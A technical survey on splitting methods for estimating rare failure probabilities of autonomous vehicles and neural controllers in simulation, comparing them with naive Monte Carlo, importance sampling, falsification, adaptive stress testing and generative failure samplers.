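# Splitting Methods for Estimating Rare Failures of Autonomous Vehicles and Neural Controllers

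## Failure probabilities in closed-loop simulation and the idea of splitting

Splitting methods use simulation to estimate the probability of rare events. The tester keeps the runs that came closest to the event, makes variants of them, keeps the closest variants, and repeats this until the event is common, rather than waiting for it to occur among independent random runs. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. Kahn and Harris introduced the idea around 1950 to study the passage of particles through matter. Versions that automatically set the thresholds for keeping a run appeared in the 2000s under several names, as *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) recounts. Statisticians mostly use the name "adaptive multilevel splitting" and structural engineers "subset simulation", but *Fluctuation Analysis of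 Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats the two as one method.

Splitting is well suited to self-driving cars and neural drone controllers. A mature system fails so rarely that almost every test ends safely, and road testing alone would take hundreds of millions of miles or more. Developers therefore test mostly in simulation, which removes the danger, but they still have to estimate a failure probability of one in ten thousand, or one in a million, from a limited number of runs.

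### The closed loop and the failure probability

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) simulates a highway lane change. The car under test drives in the centre lane at 20 metres per second, and a stationary obstacle blocks the lane 25 metres ahead. A slow car further on cuts into the overtaking lane after 0.6 seconds. Another merges from the right after one second, so braking hard is not an easy solution either. The run lasts four seconds, divided into 40 equal steps.

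At each time step, a lidar detector reports the positions of the other vehicles, with some error. The simulation replaces the detector with a statistical model of its errors. A tracker estimates the vehicles' positions and speeds from the reports so far, and a controller chooses an acceleration and a rate of turn. The detector, tracker and controller together form the policy, which is the system under test and turns observations into actions at each time step.

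The simulation is closed-loop because the policy's actions change what it observes next. Suppose the detector misses the slow car for three steps. The tracker extrapolates from an old position, the controller steers towards a closing gap, and the car's sensors then record the traffic from a new angle, with less room to spare. Replaying a recorded drive to the detector would reveal the three misses but not their consequences. Innes and Ramamoorthy note that driving failures often come from errors that accumulate over dependent states in this way, rather than from one bad instant.

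The tester draws all the random conditions of a run, written $X$, from the base distribution $P_0$. In the lane change, only the sensor errors are random. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) also randomizes the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the behaviour of the other drivers. If the software itself is deterministic, $X$ determines the whole run.

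The tester then needs a safety score $f(X)$, a number that falls as the run comes closer to failure. Norden and colleagues use the minimum time-to-collision: at each step, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present velocities, and over the whole run the smallest such value. In the lane change it starts at no more than 1.25 seconds, because the car is closing a gap of 25 metres at 20 metres per second. With a failure threshold $\gamma$, the failure probability is

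$$p = P_0\big(f(X) < \gamma\big).$$

The threshold $\gamma$ is a choice, and at the 0.1 seconds that Norden and colleagues use, a "failure" includes some near misses as well as every crash. $p$ is the probability of failure in a single simulated run, for one kind of scene and under one assumed $P_0$.

### Why counting failures is too slow

The obvious estimator is naive Monte Carlo: draw $N$ independent runs from $P_0$, count the failures, divide by $N$. Each run either fails or does not, so the variance of the estimate is $p(1-p)/N$. What matters for a small probability is the relative error $e$, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by $p$:

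$$e = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{1-p}{p\,e^2}.$$

Estimating a failure probability of $p = 10^{-4}$ with a relative error of 10% takes 999,900 runs. At four seconds each, that is about 46 days of simulated driving for a single scene. This is too long for developers who update their software every day.

With a smaller budget of 3,700 runs, the relative error is 164%, so the estimate is close to noise. About 69% of such tests would produce no failures and an estimate of zero, while a test with exactly one failure would give an estimate of $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$, nearly three times the true value. An estimate of zero is also weak evidence of safety. Under the Bayesian reading in *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015), if every value of $p$ was equally plausible beforehand, 3,700 safe runs still leave a one-in-twenty chance that $p$ exceeds $8 \times 10^{-4}$,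 eight times the true value.

The accuracy of naive Monte Carlo depends only on $p$ and $N$, not on the dimension of $X$ or the number and shape of the failure regions. Beck and Zuev stress this advantage. Every faster method loses some of this robustness.

### The splitting identity

Choose a descending series of levels, intermediate thresholds of the safety score:

$$\infty = L_0 > L_1 > \dots > L_K = \gamma.$$

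A run that scores below $L_2$ also scores below $L_1$, so the sets of runs nest inside one another. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance of getting below $L_2$ is the chance of getting below $L_1$ times the chance of getting below $L_2$ given that the run is already below $L_1$. Doing the same at every level gives

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P_0\big(f(X) < L_k \,\big|\, f(X) < L_{k-1}\big).$$

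This factorization is exact for any choice of levels, and it can replace one tiny probability with several moderate ones that are easier to estimate. For example, a probability of $10^{-4}$ can be split into four factors of 0.1, and a thousand independent runs estimate a factor of 0.1 with a relative standard error of about 9.5%.

Two practical problems remain. We don't know beforehand which levels would give factors of 0.1, and each factor after the first requires runs drawn from the base distribution *given* that they score below the previous level. Drawing from $P_0$ and discarding runs that score too high would produce such runs, but at the deeper levels this would take as many simulations as naive Monte Carlo.

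### Adaptive multilevel splitting, step by step

Adaptive multilevel splitting (AMS) solves both problems as it goes along. It sets each level during the run, by discarding a fixed share of the safest runs, and it uses the survivors as starting points for new ones. With 1,000 runs per stage and a share of 90%, the lane change would go like this:

1. Score. Draw 1,000 runs from $P_0$, simulate them and compute the minimum time-to-collision of each.
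2. Sort. Put the runs in order of score and set the level $L_1$ so that the 100 most dangerous runs lie below it. The first factor is then 0.1 by construction.
3. Discard the 900 safest runs.
4. Copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 runs again.
5. Vary the copies at random, in such a way that each still scores below $L_1$ and the whole set still follows the base distribution restricted to such runs.
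6. Go back to sorting. Once the next level would fall below $\gamma$, use $\gamma$ itself as the level, count the share of runs below it, and multiply all the factors.

Suppose the first three levels come out at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 seconds, and that 106 of the 1,000 runs in the fourth stage score below 0.1 seconds. The estimate is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.106$, or $1.06 \times 10^{-4}$. (The figures are invented.)

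Step 5 is the delicate step. If the variants drifted towards dangerous but very improbable conditions, the fractions would no longer be conditional probabilities under $P_0$, and their product would not estimate the failure probability.

A common way to make new samples follow the correct conditional distribution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes repeated small random changes and accepts or rejects each one. Beck and Zuev describe a version suited to long vectors of random inputs. It starts from a surviving run and proposes a slightly different value for each component of its $X$. It keeps the new value if that value is at least as likely under $P_0$ as the old one, and otherwise keeps it with probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. It then simulates the altered run. If this run still scores below the level, it becomes the new sample; otherwise the old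 run is counted again. Each step preserves the conditional distribution, and the survivors already follow it, so the usual warm-up period of MCMC is unnecessary. Very small changes give near-duplicates, while large ones mostly push the run back above the level, and each rejected run uses a full simulation only to produce an exact duplicate. Beck and Zuev suggest tuning the size of the changes until the tester accepts between 30% and 50% of the proposals.

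### What the estimate costs and how far off it is

The first stage of the example requires 1,000 simulations. Each later stage requires 900, because the 100 survivors already have their scores. Four stages therefore require 3,700 simulations.

Suppose for now that all the runs in a stage are independent. The squared relative error of the estimate is then approximately the sum of the squared relative errors of the factors. Each factor contributes $0.9/(1000 \times 0.1) = 0.009$, so the four factors together give 0.036, and the relative error is the square root of that, or 19%. Naive Monte Carlo had a relative error of 164% with the same 3,700 runs, and would need about 278,000 runs to reach 19%.

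Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) point out in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that equal factors are the best choice for a given number of levels. Three levels with a factor of 0.5 and a last one with 0.0008 also multiply to $10^{-4}$, but the last factor is then estimated from fewer than one expected failure in 1,000 runs, which raises the relative error of the whole estimate to 112%. This is why levels are set by rank rather than by guesswork about time-to-collision.

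How large a share of runs to discard at each stage is less clear. Bréhier and colleagues show that, with independent copies and many runs, it is best to discard one run at a time. By their formula, about 9,400 simulations would then give 10% error at $p = 10^{-4}$, compared with roughly 13,300 if each stage keeps a tenth of the runs. Norden and colleagues see a practical reason to discard more, because there are then fewer stages and the tester can simulate all the replacements within a stage in parallel. For MCMC variants, *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) reports about the same efficiency for any surviving share between 0.1 and 0.3.

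The assumption of independence is the weak point in the figure of 19%. Variants of the same run resemble it and one another, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand fresh draws. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) expresses this as an effective sample size of $n/(1+c)$, where $c$ measures the correlation between successive samples. Beck and Zuev put $c$ at about 3 when the tester has chosen the size of the random changes well, which means that 1,000 correlated runs are worth 250 independent ones. Their error formula, with the surviving share $p_0$ and the total number of runs $N$, is

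$$e^2 = \frac{(1+c)(1-p_0)}{N p_0}\left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln p_0}\right)^{r},$$

with an exponent $r$ between 2 and 3. In the example the bracket is simply the number of levels, four. With $r = 2$, which Beck and Zuev found a good approximation in numerical experiments, the relative error comes to 39%, double the independent figure. (That is slightly harsh, since the first stage really is independent; allowing for it gives 34%.) With $r = 3$, the case in which the errors of the stages all push the same way, it would be 79%.

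So the honest comparison at 3,700 runs is something like 39% against 164%. Whether that is impressive depends on how rare the failure is. The same formula, with $c = 3$, $r = 2$ and a surviving share of 0.1, gives these costs for a relative error of 10%:

| Failure probability per run | Naive Monte Carlo | Splitting with correlated copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 runs | 14,000 runs |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 runs | 32,000 runs |
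| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million runs | 58,000 runs |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million runs | 130,000 runs |

Splitting takes more computation than naive Monte Carlo when the failure probability $p$ is one in a hundred, but nearly 800 times less when $p$ is one in a million. Computation grows with $1/p$ for naive Monte Carlo but with a power of the logarithm of $1/p$ for splitting, so making failures ten times rarer adds a stage to splitting rather than multiplying its total computation by ten.

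Dependence also affects whether the estimate is unbiased, or correct on average. Norden and colleagues call AMS unbiased and cite Bréhier and colleagues, but the cited proof covers the ideal case, in which every replacement is a fresh independent draw from the correct conditional distribution. Bréhier and colleagues call that assumption "a severe limitation" in practice and note that MCMC introduces correlation and some bias, which fade as the number of MCMC steps grows. According to *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017), the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ and is negligible compared with the spread of the estimate.

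A worse problem, which these formulas do not cover, arises if the lane change can fail in two quite different ways and all 100 survivors of an early stage happen to be heading for the same one. Small random changes to those survivors may then never find the other. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples, and how freely the MCMC steps move between regions, limit which kinds of failure AMS discovers. An estimate that misses one kind of failure can look stable within a run and still be too low.

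### Importance sampling, the main alternative

Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution $q$, under which failures are common, and corrects for this by counting each failing run as its likelihood ratio instead of as 1. This ratio is the run's probability density under $P_0$ divided by its density under $q$. The best possible $q$ is the base distribution restricted to failures, but writing it down requires knowing $p$ already, so the tester must guess or learn an approximation. A good approximation can greatly reduce the error. For linear systems with Gaussian inputs, Beck and Zuev cite a scheme whose relative error is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ however rare the failure, so 100 runs give a relative error of about 10%. Neural driving policies do not meet these conditions, and their likelihood ratios can vary widely. Suppose the detector misses a neighbouring car in 1% of time steps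 under $P_0$, independently at each step, and the tester raises this to 10%. Over 40 steps, a failing run with three misses gets a weight of 0.034 and one with ten misses a weight of about 0.000000002, so a few runs dominate the average. Innes and Ramamoorthy add that methods which learn $q$ from earlier simulations are not guaranteed to converge. Splitting needs neither $q$ nor likelihood ratios against it, which is the main reason to prefer it when runs are long and $X$ has many components.

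### What the tester needs to see

Splitting treats the policy as a black box. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a black box as a system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, and places large neural networks in the latter group. In the steps above, the tester supplies $X$ and gets back one number, $f(X)$. Norden and colleagues point out that a manufacturer can therefore have its software tested without disclosing how it works, and that the procedure is no harder to apply when the perception system uses deep learning.

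Corso and colleagues distinguish algorithms that only need to map a whole series of disturbances to a finished run from those that must be able to simulate a single time step from a given state. The second kind needs a simulator that can save its state partway through a run and restore it later. In a closed loop, the saved state has to include any information the policy carries between time steps, such as the tracker's estimates of the other cars, or the restored run will not continue as the original would have.

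How much access a splitting method needs to the simulator depends on how it creates variants of a run. Norden and colleagues, testing the commercial driver-assistance system OpenPilot, perturb the settings of a surviving run and simulate the whole run again, which requires only the run's score. Innes and Ramamoorthy copy a surviving lane change up to the moment its score first drops below the level, then simulate only the remainder with new sensor errors.

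## Finding a failure and estimating how often failures happen

Unlike splitting, much of the work on testing driving software in simulation looks for failures without estimating how probable they are. Corso and colleagues sort the field into three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. Some recent generative models are designed for a fourth task, producing failures in the proportions in which they would occur. These tasks are easy to confuse because the same simulator and safety score can be used for all four.

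### Four questions about one policy

The conditions $x$ have probability density $\pi_0(x)$ under the base distribution $P_0$. As before, a run fails when its safety score $f(x)$ is below $\gamma$.

Falsification asks whether there is any failure. The answer is a single $x$ with $f(x) < \gamma$, however unlikely that $x$ may be.

A tester who asks which failure is most likely also wants one run, but a particular one:

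$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, \pi_0(x) \quad \text{subject to } f(x) < \gamma.$$

What failures look like in proportion is a matter of a whole distribution. If 70% of the crashes under $P_0$ begin with a missed detection, then about 70% of the samples should too. The failure distribution has the density

$$\pi_{\text{fail}}(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x) < \gamma\}}{p},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a failing run and 0 for any other.

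The probability of failure is $p = P_0(f(X) < \gamma)$. It is also the denominator in the failure distribution, but it can't be determined from samples of failures alone, because even a thousand perfect samples could look the same whether the policy fails once in a hundred runs or once in a billion. Splitting provides both an estimate of $p$ and samples of failures. The product of the fractions of runs that pass at each level estimates $p$, and the runs that pass the last level are approximate, correlated samples from the failure distribution.

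### How falsification works

A falsifier uses optimisation to search for a failure. It picks conditions within an allowed range, simulates the run, computes the safety score, and uses an optimiser to propose new conditions that should score lower. It stops as soon as a score falls below $\gamma$. The loop does not use $P_0$, so the tester only has to specify which conditions are allowed.

The score is often a robustness value, which measures how much a run satisfies or violates a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for stating requirements on signals over time. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must always be at least 500 feet apart horizontally or at least 100 feet apart vertically. Each margin is the actual separation minus the required one, and the robustness at one moment is the larger of the two margins. If the aircraft are 700 feet apart horizontally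 and 130 feet apart vertically, the margins are 200 and 30, so the robustness is 200. At 450 feet and 90 feet, the margins are −50 and −10, so the robustness is −10 and the run has failed. The robustness of the whole run is the lowest value over all moments.

Other falsifiers plan a path to failure by growing a tree of partial runs from the starting state towards randomly chosen states. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, note that this requires a sensible measure of the distance between two simulator states and direct access to those states, which many simulators don't provide.

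Lee and colleagues also point out that failure is almost always reachable in many domains. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it. A falsifier can correctly report this as a failure, but the developer learns little from it. An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. Thousands of independent safe runs from $P_0$ put an upper limit on $p$ at a stated confidence, but the same number of safe runs from an optimiser does not, because the optimiser did not draw them from $P_0$.

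### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues developed for aircraft, brings $P_0$ into the search. A reinforcement-learning agent controls the disturbances. At each time step it might choose a gust of wind or another pilot's manoeuvre, and the system under test responds. Over many runs the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends safely, at a distance } d \text{ from failure,} \\ \log \pi_0(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step,} \end{cases}$$

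with $x_t$ the disturbance and $s_t$ the state of the simulation at step $t$. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying densities, so the last line adds up to the log density of the whole run, and among failing runs the most likely one earns the most. The bonus $R_E$ has to be large enough for this to work. If $R_E + d$ is only 10, a safe run earns more than any failure whose density is over $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times lower.

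Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only the compiled software and could not see its internal state, so their search chooses only the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying them. The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences. It gives priority to branches that have led to high rewards or that it has rarely tried, finishes each run with random seeds, and updates the branches with the result.

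They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. For the other 82, they could not tell whether no collision was reachable or the search had missed one. In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot takes to respond, so one pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. They reported such patterns to the developers of ACAS X.

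*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning finds failures with higher probability than tree search does, and finds them more efficiently. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported that in practice the method tends to find collisions that the car could not have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the search to find a wider range of failures.

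The density of the most likely failure is also easy to mistake for a probability. Lee and colleagues give $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for one of the altitude-crossing encounters and call it an unnormalized measure of likelihood. Its value depends on the units. With one continuous disturbance per step, measuring that disturbance in feet instead of metres divides the density by 3.28 at every step, and by about $4 \times 10^{20}$ over 40 steps. The probability of a near mid-air collision is a separate quantity, which Lee and colleagues quote as $1.744 \times 10^{-4}$ per encounter for a later version of ACAS X, from nearly six million encounters generated with the same traffic model.

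### Two policies in the wrong order

Suppose a car measures the distance and speed of two neighbouring cars, and the four measurement errors are independent and normally distributed. In units of their standard deviations:

- Policy A fails only when all four errors lie within 0.125 of zero. (A software bug that appears only with near-perfect readings would do this.) It has a single failure region, in the middle of ordinary conditions, with a probability of about $10^{-4}$.
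- Policy B fails only when all four errors exceed 2.77 in size. It has 16 failure regions, one for each combination of signs, with a total probability of about $10^{-9}$.

If a falsifier spreads its first 1,000 runs evenly over errors between −5 and 5, it will find on average about 40 failures of policy B, in nearly all of the 16 regions, and 0.0004 failures of policy A. Further optimisation widens this gap if the safety score falls steadily as the errors grow, because following the score then moves the search towards B's failures and away from A's. A tester who counts the failures found, or times the first one, would release A and send B back for repair, although A fails 100,000 times as often as B.

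Naive Monte Carlo with 100,000 runs would probably distinguish A from B, with about ten failures of A and none of B. Splitting may not distinguish them if the safety score outside A's small failure region doesn't indicate how close a run is to it. In that case, no series of levels leads into the region, and the estimate depends on whether one of the first runs happens to land there.

Adaptive stress testing would rank these two correctly if it found A's failure, because A's region contains the most likely conditions. But ranking policies by their most likely failure can also give the wrong order. In another version of the lane change, the detector has a 1% chance of missing the slow car at each of the 40 time steps, independently of the other steps. Policy C crashes whenever the detector misses the car in three or more steps. Policy D crashes only when the detector misses the car in both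 of the first two steps.

C's most likely failing runs have exactly three misses, and each has a probability of $0.01^3 \times 0.99^{37}$, or $6.9 \times 10^{-7}$. D's most likely failing run has misses only at the first two steps, with a probability of $6.8 \times 10^{-5}$. By this measure D is 99 times worse. But C fails in 0.75% of runs and D in only 0.01%, because there are 9,880 ways to place three misses among 40 steps, while a single run accounts for about two thirds of D's failure probability.

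### Generating many failures

Samples from the failure distribution would at least show that C's failures are many and varied. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) try to produce such samples for a simulated car at a four-way intersection. The car sees one other vehicle through a noisy sensor, and the random input of interest is the series of 23 observation errors. They train a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into structured samples step by step, to generate error series that cause a collision.

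In each round of training, the model generates error series, the simulator runs them, and the model trains again on the tenth that brought the vehicles closest together. These rounds resemble the levels of splitting, but the method does not multiply fractions or use an MCMC step to keep the samples in proportion to $P_0$. Wang and colleagues therefore check the proportions afterwards against more than 1,000 collisions for each direction of approach, sampled by naive Monte Carlo over three weeks on a computer cluster. Their three measures are the "failure rate", which is the share of generated runs that crash; density, which is high when the generated runs match the common kinds of failure; and coverage, which is high when they span the full variety of failures.

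| Road the other car comes from | Failure probability, from naive Monte Carlo | Share of generated runs that crash | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | $7.57 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.48% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| East | $9.25 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.60% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| West | $2.17 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.94% | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| South | $1.45 \times 10^{-6}$ | 21.34% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The southern approach is the safest, with a failure probability more than 500 times lower than that of the northern approach, yet the generator has by far its highest "failure rate" there. Despite its name, this rate measures how little computation the generator wastes on safe runs. The failure probabilities in the table come entirely from naive Monte Carlo. The generated runs give a good picture of what failures look like except in the west, where coverage is only 0.43. The cross-entropy method, a simpler learned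 sampler, found no failures in the south, and in the east it produced too many failures of kinds that are rare under $P_0$.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, start from a diffusion model of ordinary traffic and push selected vehicles towards a collision with the car under test. A penalty limits how far the result may stray from ordinary traffic. Leaving out an optional term, the method minimises

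$$\mathbb{E}_{P_u}[\Phi] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P_u \,\|\, P_0),$$

where $P_u$ is the altered traffic distribution, $\Phi$ is low for runs that fail, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

The divergence from $P_0$ can give a lower bound on the failure probability $p$. Any distribution under which every run fails has a divergence of at least $-\ln p$, and the failure distribution attains this minimum, which is 9.2 for $p = 10^{-4}$. If a generator produced only failures and its divergence $D$ were known, $p$ would be at least $e^{-D}$. Guo and colleagues do not compute this bound and use the penalty to keep the traffic realistic. The identity that equates their penalty with the divergence also does not cover one of their steps, which pulls each half-finished sample towards a planned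 pattern of interaction.

Guo and colleagues' method is good at finding failures. On scenes from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, 60.29% of the runs ended in a collision, against 51.28% for the best earlier method. On a second set, nuPlan, the share was 78.57%. These percentages depend heavily on the generator's settings. In one comparison, the share was 3.57% with only the term for feasible driving switched on and 87.86% with only the adversarial term. Guo and colleagues then trained the driving policy on the failures, which reduced its failure rate under the same kind of attack by 30% to 37.5% on separate test scenes.

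### When adversarial traffic still gives an estimate

A tester can use an adversary to make failures common and still estimate the failure probability, if the tester records how much more likely the adversary made each altered action. This is importance sampling applied one manoeuvre at a time. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) do this for highway driving in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*.

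They first build ordinary traffic from recorded human driving. Every second, each surrounding vehicle draws one of 33 manoeuvres with the frequencies in the data. To make the traffic adversarial, they compute the criticality of each manoeuvre, which is the probability that a human driver would make it, times the chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. The most critical vehicle, if there is one at that moment, then draws its manoeuvre $a$ from a mixture $q$: with probability $\varepsilon$ from the human frequencies, and otherwise in proportion to criticality. All the others drive normally. The estimate over $N$ tests is

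$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{test } i \text{ ends in an accident}\} \prod_{t} \frac{P_0(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{q(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})},$$

where the product runs over the altered draws in that test.

Suppose a human driver would cut in with a probability of 0.001, that this is the only dangerous manoeuvre, and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The adversary then cuts in with a probability of 0.5005. A crash that follows a cut-in counts as $0.001/0.5005$, or about 0.002 of an accident. If the adversary stays in its lane instead, the test carries a weight of 2 from then on. The average weight is 1, so the estimate stays correct on average. Without the weights, each crash after a cut-in would count about 500 times more than it should.

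Feng and colleagues keep the weights from varying wildly by altering only about 1.7% of the nearby vehicles' manoeuvres for one of the two cars they tested and 1.5% for the other. In a 400-metre test, that is roughly one or two manoeuvres out of about 90. The mixture also helps, because it caps each ratio at $1/\varepsilon$. The researchers use simple stand-in models of the car under test to judge which manoeuvres are dangerous. A poor stand-in makes the estimate converge more slowly but does not bias it, because the weights correct for whatever $q$ the tester used.

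The second car, trained by deep reinforcement learning, had 0.046 accidents per test in the adversarial traffic. After weighting, the estimate was one accident in 1.54 million miles, or about $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ per test, so the unweighted rate was too high by a factor of nearly 300,000. For this car, 23,200 adversarial tests gave the same precision as 141 million tests in ordinary traffic. For the first car, the figures were 87,400 and 43.9 million. The weighted rates for five types of accident also agreed with those from ordinary traffic, within the precision of the test. These results apply to the modelled traffic and may not carry over to real roads.

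Feng and other colleagues followed this up in 2023 with *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Wang and colleagues list it among the methods that train an adversarial agent to cause collisions. That description doesn't establish whether a method also estimates how often failures happen, which depends on whether it keeps the weights.

### What developers need

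A search is usually better for debugging. A developer who wants to fix a fault needs one clear example, preferably soon, and can stop the search when it appears. A search also works without a credible $P_0$, which may take a large amount of driving data to build. Guo and colleagues show that the failures it finds can also be used for training.

Search can also compare two versions of a system, in a limited sense. Lee and colleagues run two simulators in parallel with the same seeds and reward the agent when the new system fails and the old one does not. This is useful for finding new faults, but such cases can exist even when the new system is safer overall. A list of failures therefore could not show that ACAS X is safer than its predecessor, TCAS. The evidence for that comes from probabilities. On the encounters mentioned above, the chance of a near mid-air collision fell from $2.179 \times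 10^{-4}$ with TCAS to $1.744 \times 10^{-4}$ with ACAS X, a drop of about 20%.

*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford project sponsored by the insurer Allstate, proposes scoring driving policies on the failures that adaptive stress testing finds. Its measures include the failure rate of the search, the average closing speed at impact and the average over the worst collisions. The project also trains the search to head for failures more directly, which can raise the failure rate without any change to the car. The measures may still help compare the severity of crashes under identical search settings. However, to calculate an expected loss, an insurer has to multiply severity by how often crashes happen, which the failure rate of a search doesn't measure.

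For *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), practitioners at Volvo Cars proposed 12 questions about testing. The two they rated highest were how to test end-to-end systems, in which a learned model covers the whole path from sensors to driving, and how to argue that the testing is complete. From 1,389 papers, the reviewers selected 16 on the first question, all of which they class as generating critical scenarios, and one on the second. They presented these papers to 21 practitioners. This was a quick review for a single company, with search terms aimed at end-to-end systems, so it does not measure the field as a whole.

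One of the 16, Ji and colleagues (2025), does estimate a failure probability. It applies subset simulation, the engineers' version of adaptive multilevel splitting, to car-following scenarios learned from real traffic. The practitioners said they already use similar techniques and that the main limitation is the large number of scenario variables.

They found most of the 16 methods relevant, and their objections were mainly about realism and effort. They rated highly a method that computes the hardest situations a car could still handle, because differences between systems show most clearly near that limit. They were also interested in an attack that puts patterned clothing on pedestrians, because they had seen clothing colours confuse perception in practice. They doubted that changes to individual pixels correspond to anything a camera would record, and they found the scenarios from two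 reinforcement-learning methods hard to interpret or implausible. Several methods had too many stages to fit into their existing tools, and many of their own scenarios are recorded logs that they cannot freely modify. They also asked for a common framework for comparing the methods, and said they still lack a way to set coverage targets or to know what coverage is achievable.

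## Splitting over scenario settings

Carmakers usually describe a test scenario by a list of settings, such as the starting gap, the speed of each car and the amount of rain. Splitting over scenario settings works directly on this list. The tester draws all the randomness of a run as one vector $X$ before the simulation starts. To make a variant of the run, the tester changes $X$ slightly and reruns the simulation from the beginning.

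### Moving from one scenario to a neighbour

As before, an MCMC move proposes settings close to those of a surviving run, and the tester keeps them only if the new run also scores below the current level. The rule for proposing settings must on its own leave the base distribution unchanged. The component-by-component rule described earlier does so only if the components of $X$ are independent under $P_0$. In traffic they rarely are, since fast cars tend to keep longer gaps. A common way round this is to write $X$ as a function of a vector $Z$ of independent standard normal variables and to move $Z$ instead:

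$$Z' = \sqrt{1-s^2}\;Z + s\,W,$$

where $W$ is a fresh vector of standard normal noise. Each component of $Z'$ has variance $(1-s^2)+s^2 = 1$, so $Z'$ has the same distribution as $Z$, and the tester needs no likelihood ratio. A step size $s$ of 0.1 barely changes the scenario, while $s = 1$ draws a new one.

Every proposed move requires a full simulation, even if the tester rejects it. If the tester keeps 40% of proposed moves, a copy has a 60% chance of remaining an exact duplicate after one proposal and about an 8% chance after five. But with five proposals per copy, the 900 copies in a stage need 4,500 simulations, and the earlier four-stage example needs 14,500 in total instead of 3,700.

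The method also assumes that the simulator is deterministic given $X$, because the tester computes each score once and then reuses it. Suppose the simulator draws new sensor noise for every run, and one run got below the level only because of noise that occurs in one run in 100. Its settings are not especially dangerous, so the tester will reject about 99 in 100 moves from it, however small the change to $X$. The estimate can still be correct if the noise is independent between runs and the tester never recomputes a stored score. But the method loses most of its efficiency, and the developer can't replay the failure from $X$ alone.

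Adding the random seed to $X$ makes runs reproducible but doesn't improve the moves, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated noise. The noise values themselves have to go into $X$. For a sensor with four errors per time step, a run of 40 steps adds 160 components.

### The forerunner: importance sampling on a highway

Before turning to splitting, two of the OpenPilot study's researchers tried importance sampling on a similar problem. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) simulated six cars, one of them under test, on about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California. The cars start within a 40-metre stretch, up to 25 centimetres from the centre of their lanes, at 10 to 20 metres per second.

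The other drivers follow a neural network that imitates recorded traffic. The 404 weights in its last layer are part of $X$, so each draw gives a slightly different driving style. The simulator adds more randomness to each run. Importance sampling still works because the likelihood ratio depends only on $X$, and the added randomness has the same distribution whether $X$ is drawn from the original distribution or the proposal.

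O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find a good sampling distribution $q$. Each round draws runs from the current $q$, selects the most dangerous 1%, weights them by their likelihood ratios and shifts the parameters of $q$ towards them. After many rounds, the tester draws a final set of runs from $q$ and computes the weighted estimate. Like AMS, the method lowers its threshold by rank, but it carries information between rounds in the parameters of $q$, whereas AMS keeps a population of runs.

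Those parameters need tight limits when $X$ has hundreds of components. Suppose 400 components are independent and normal and do not affect the failure, and $q$ shifts each by a fraction $\delta$ of its standard deviation. The shift multiplies the average squared weight, which drives the variance, by $e^{400\delta^2}$, or about 55 for $\delta = 0.1$ and nearly nine million for $\delta = 0.2$. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore allowed the mean of each network weight to move by at most 0.01 and kept the covariances fixed, partly for numerical stability and partly to keep the driving human-like.

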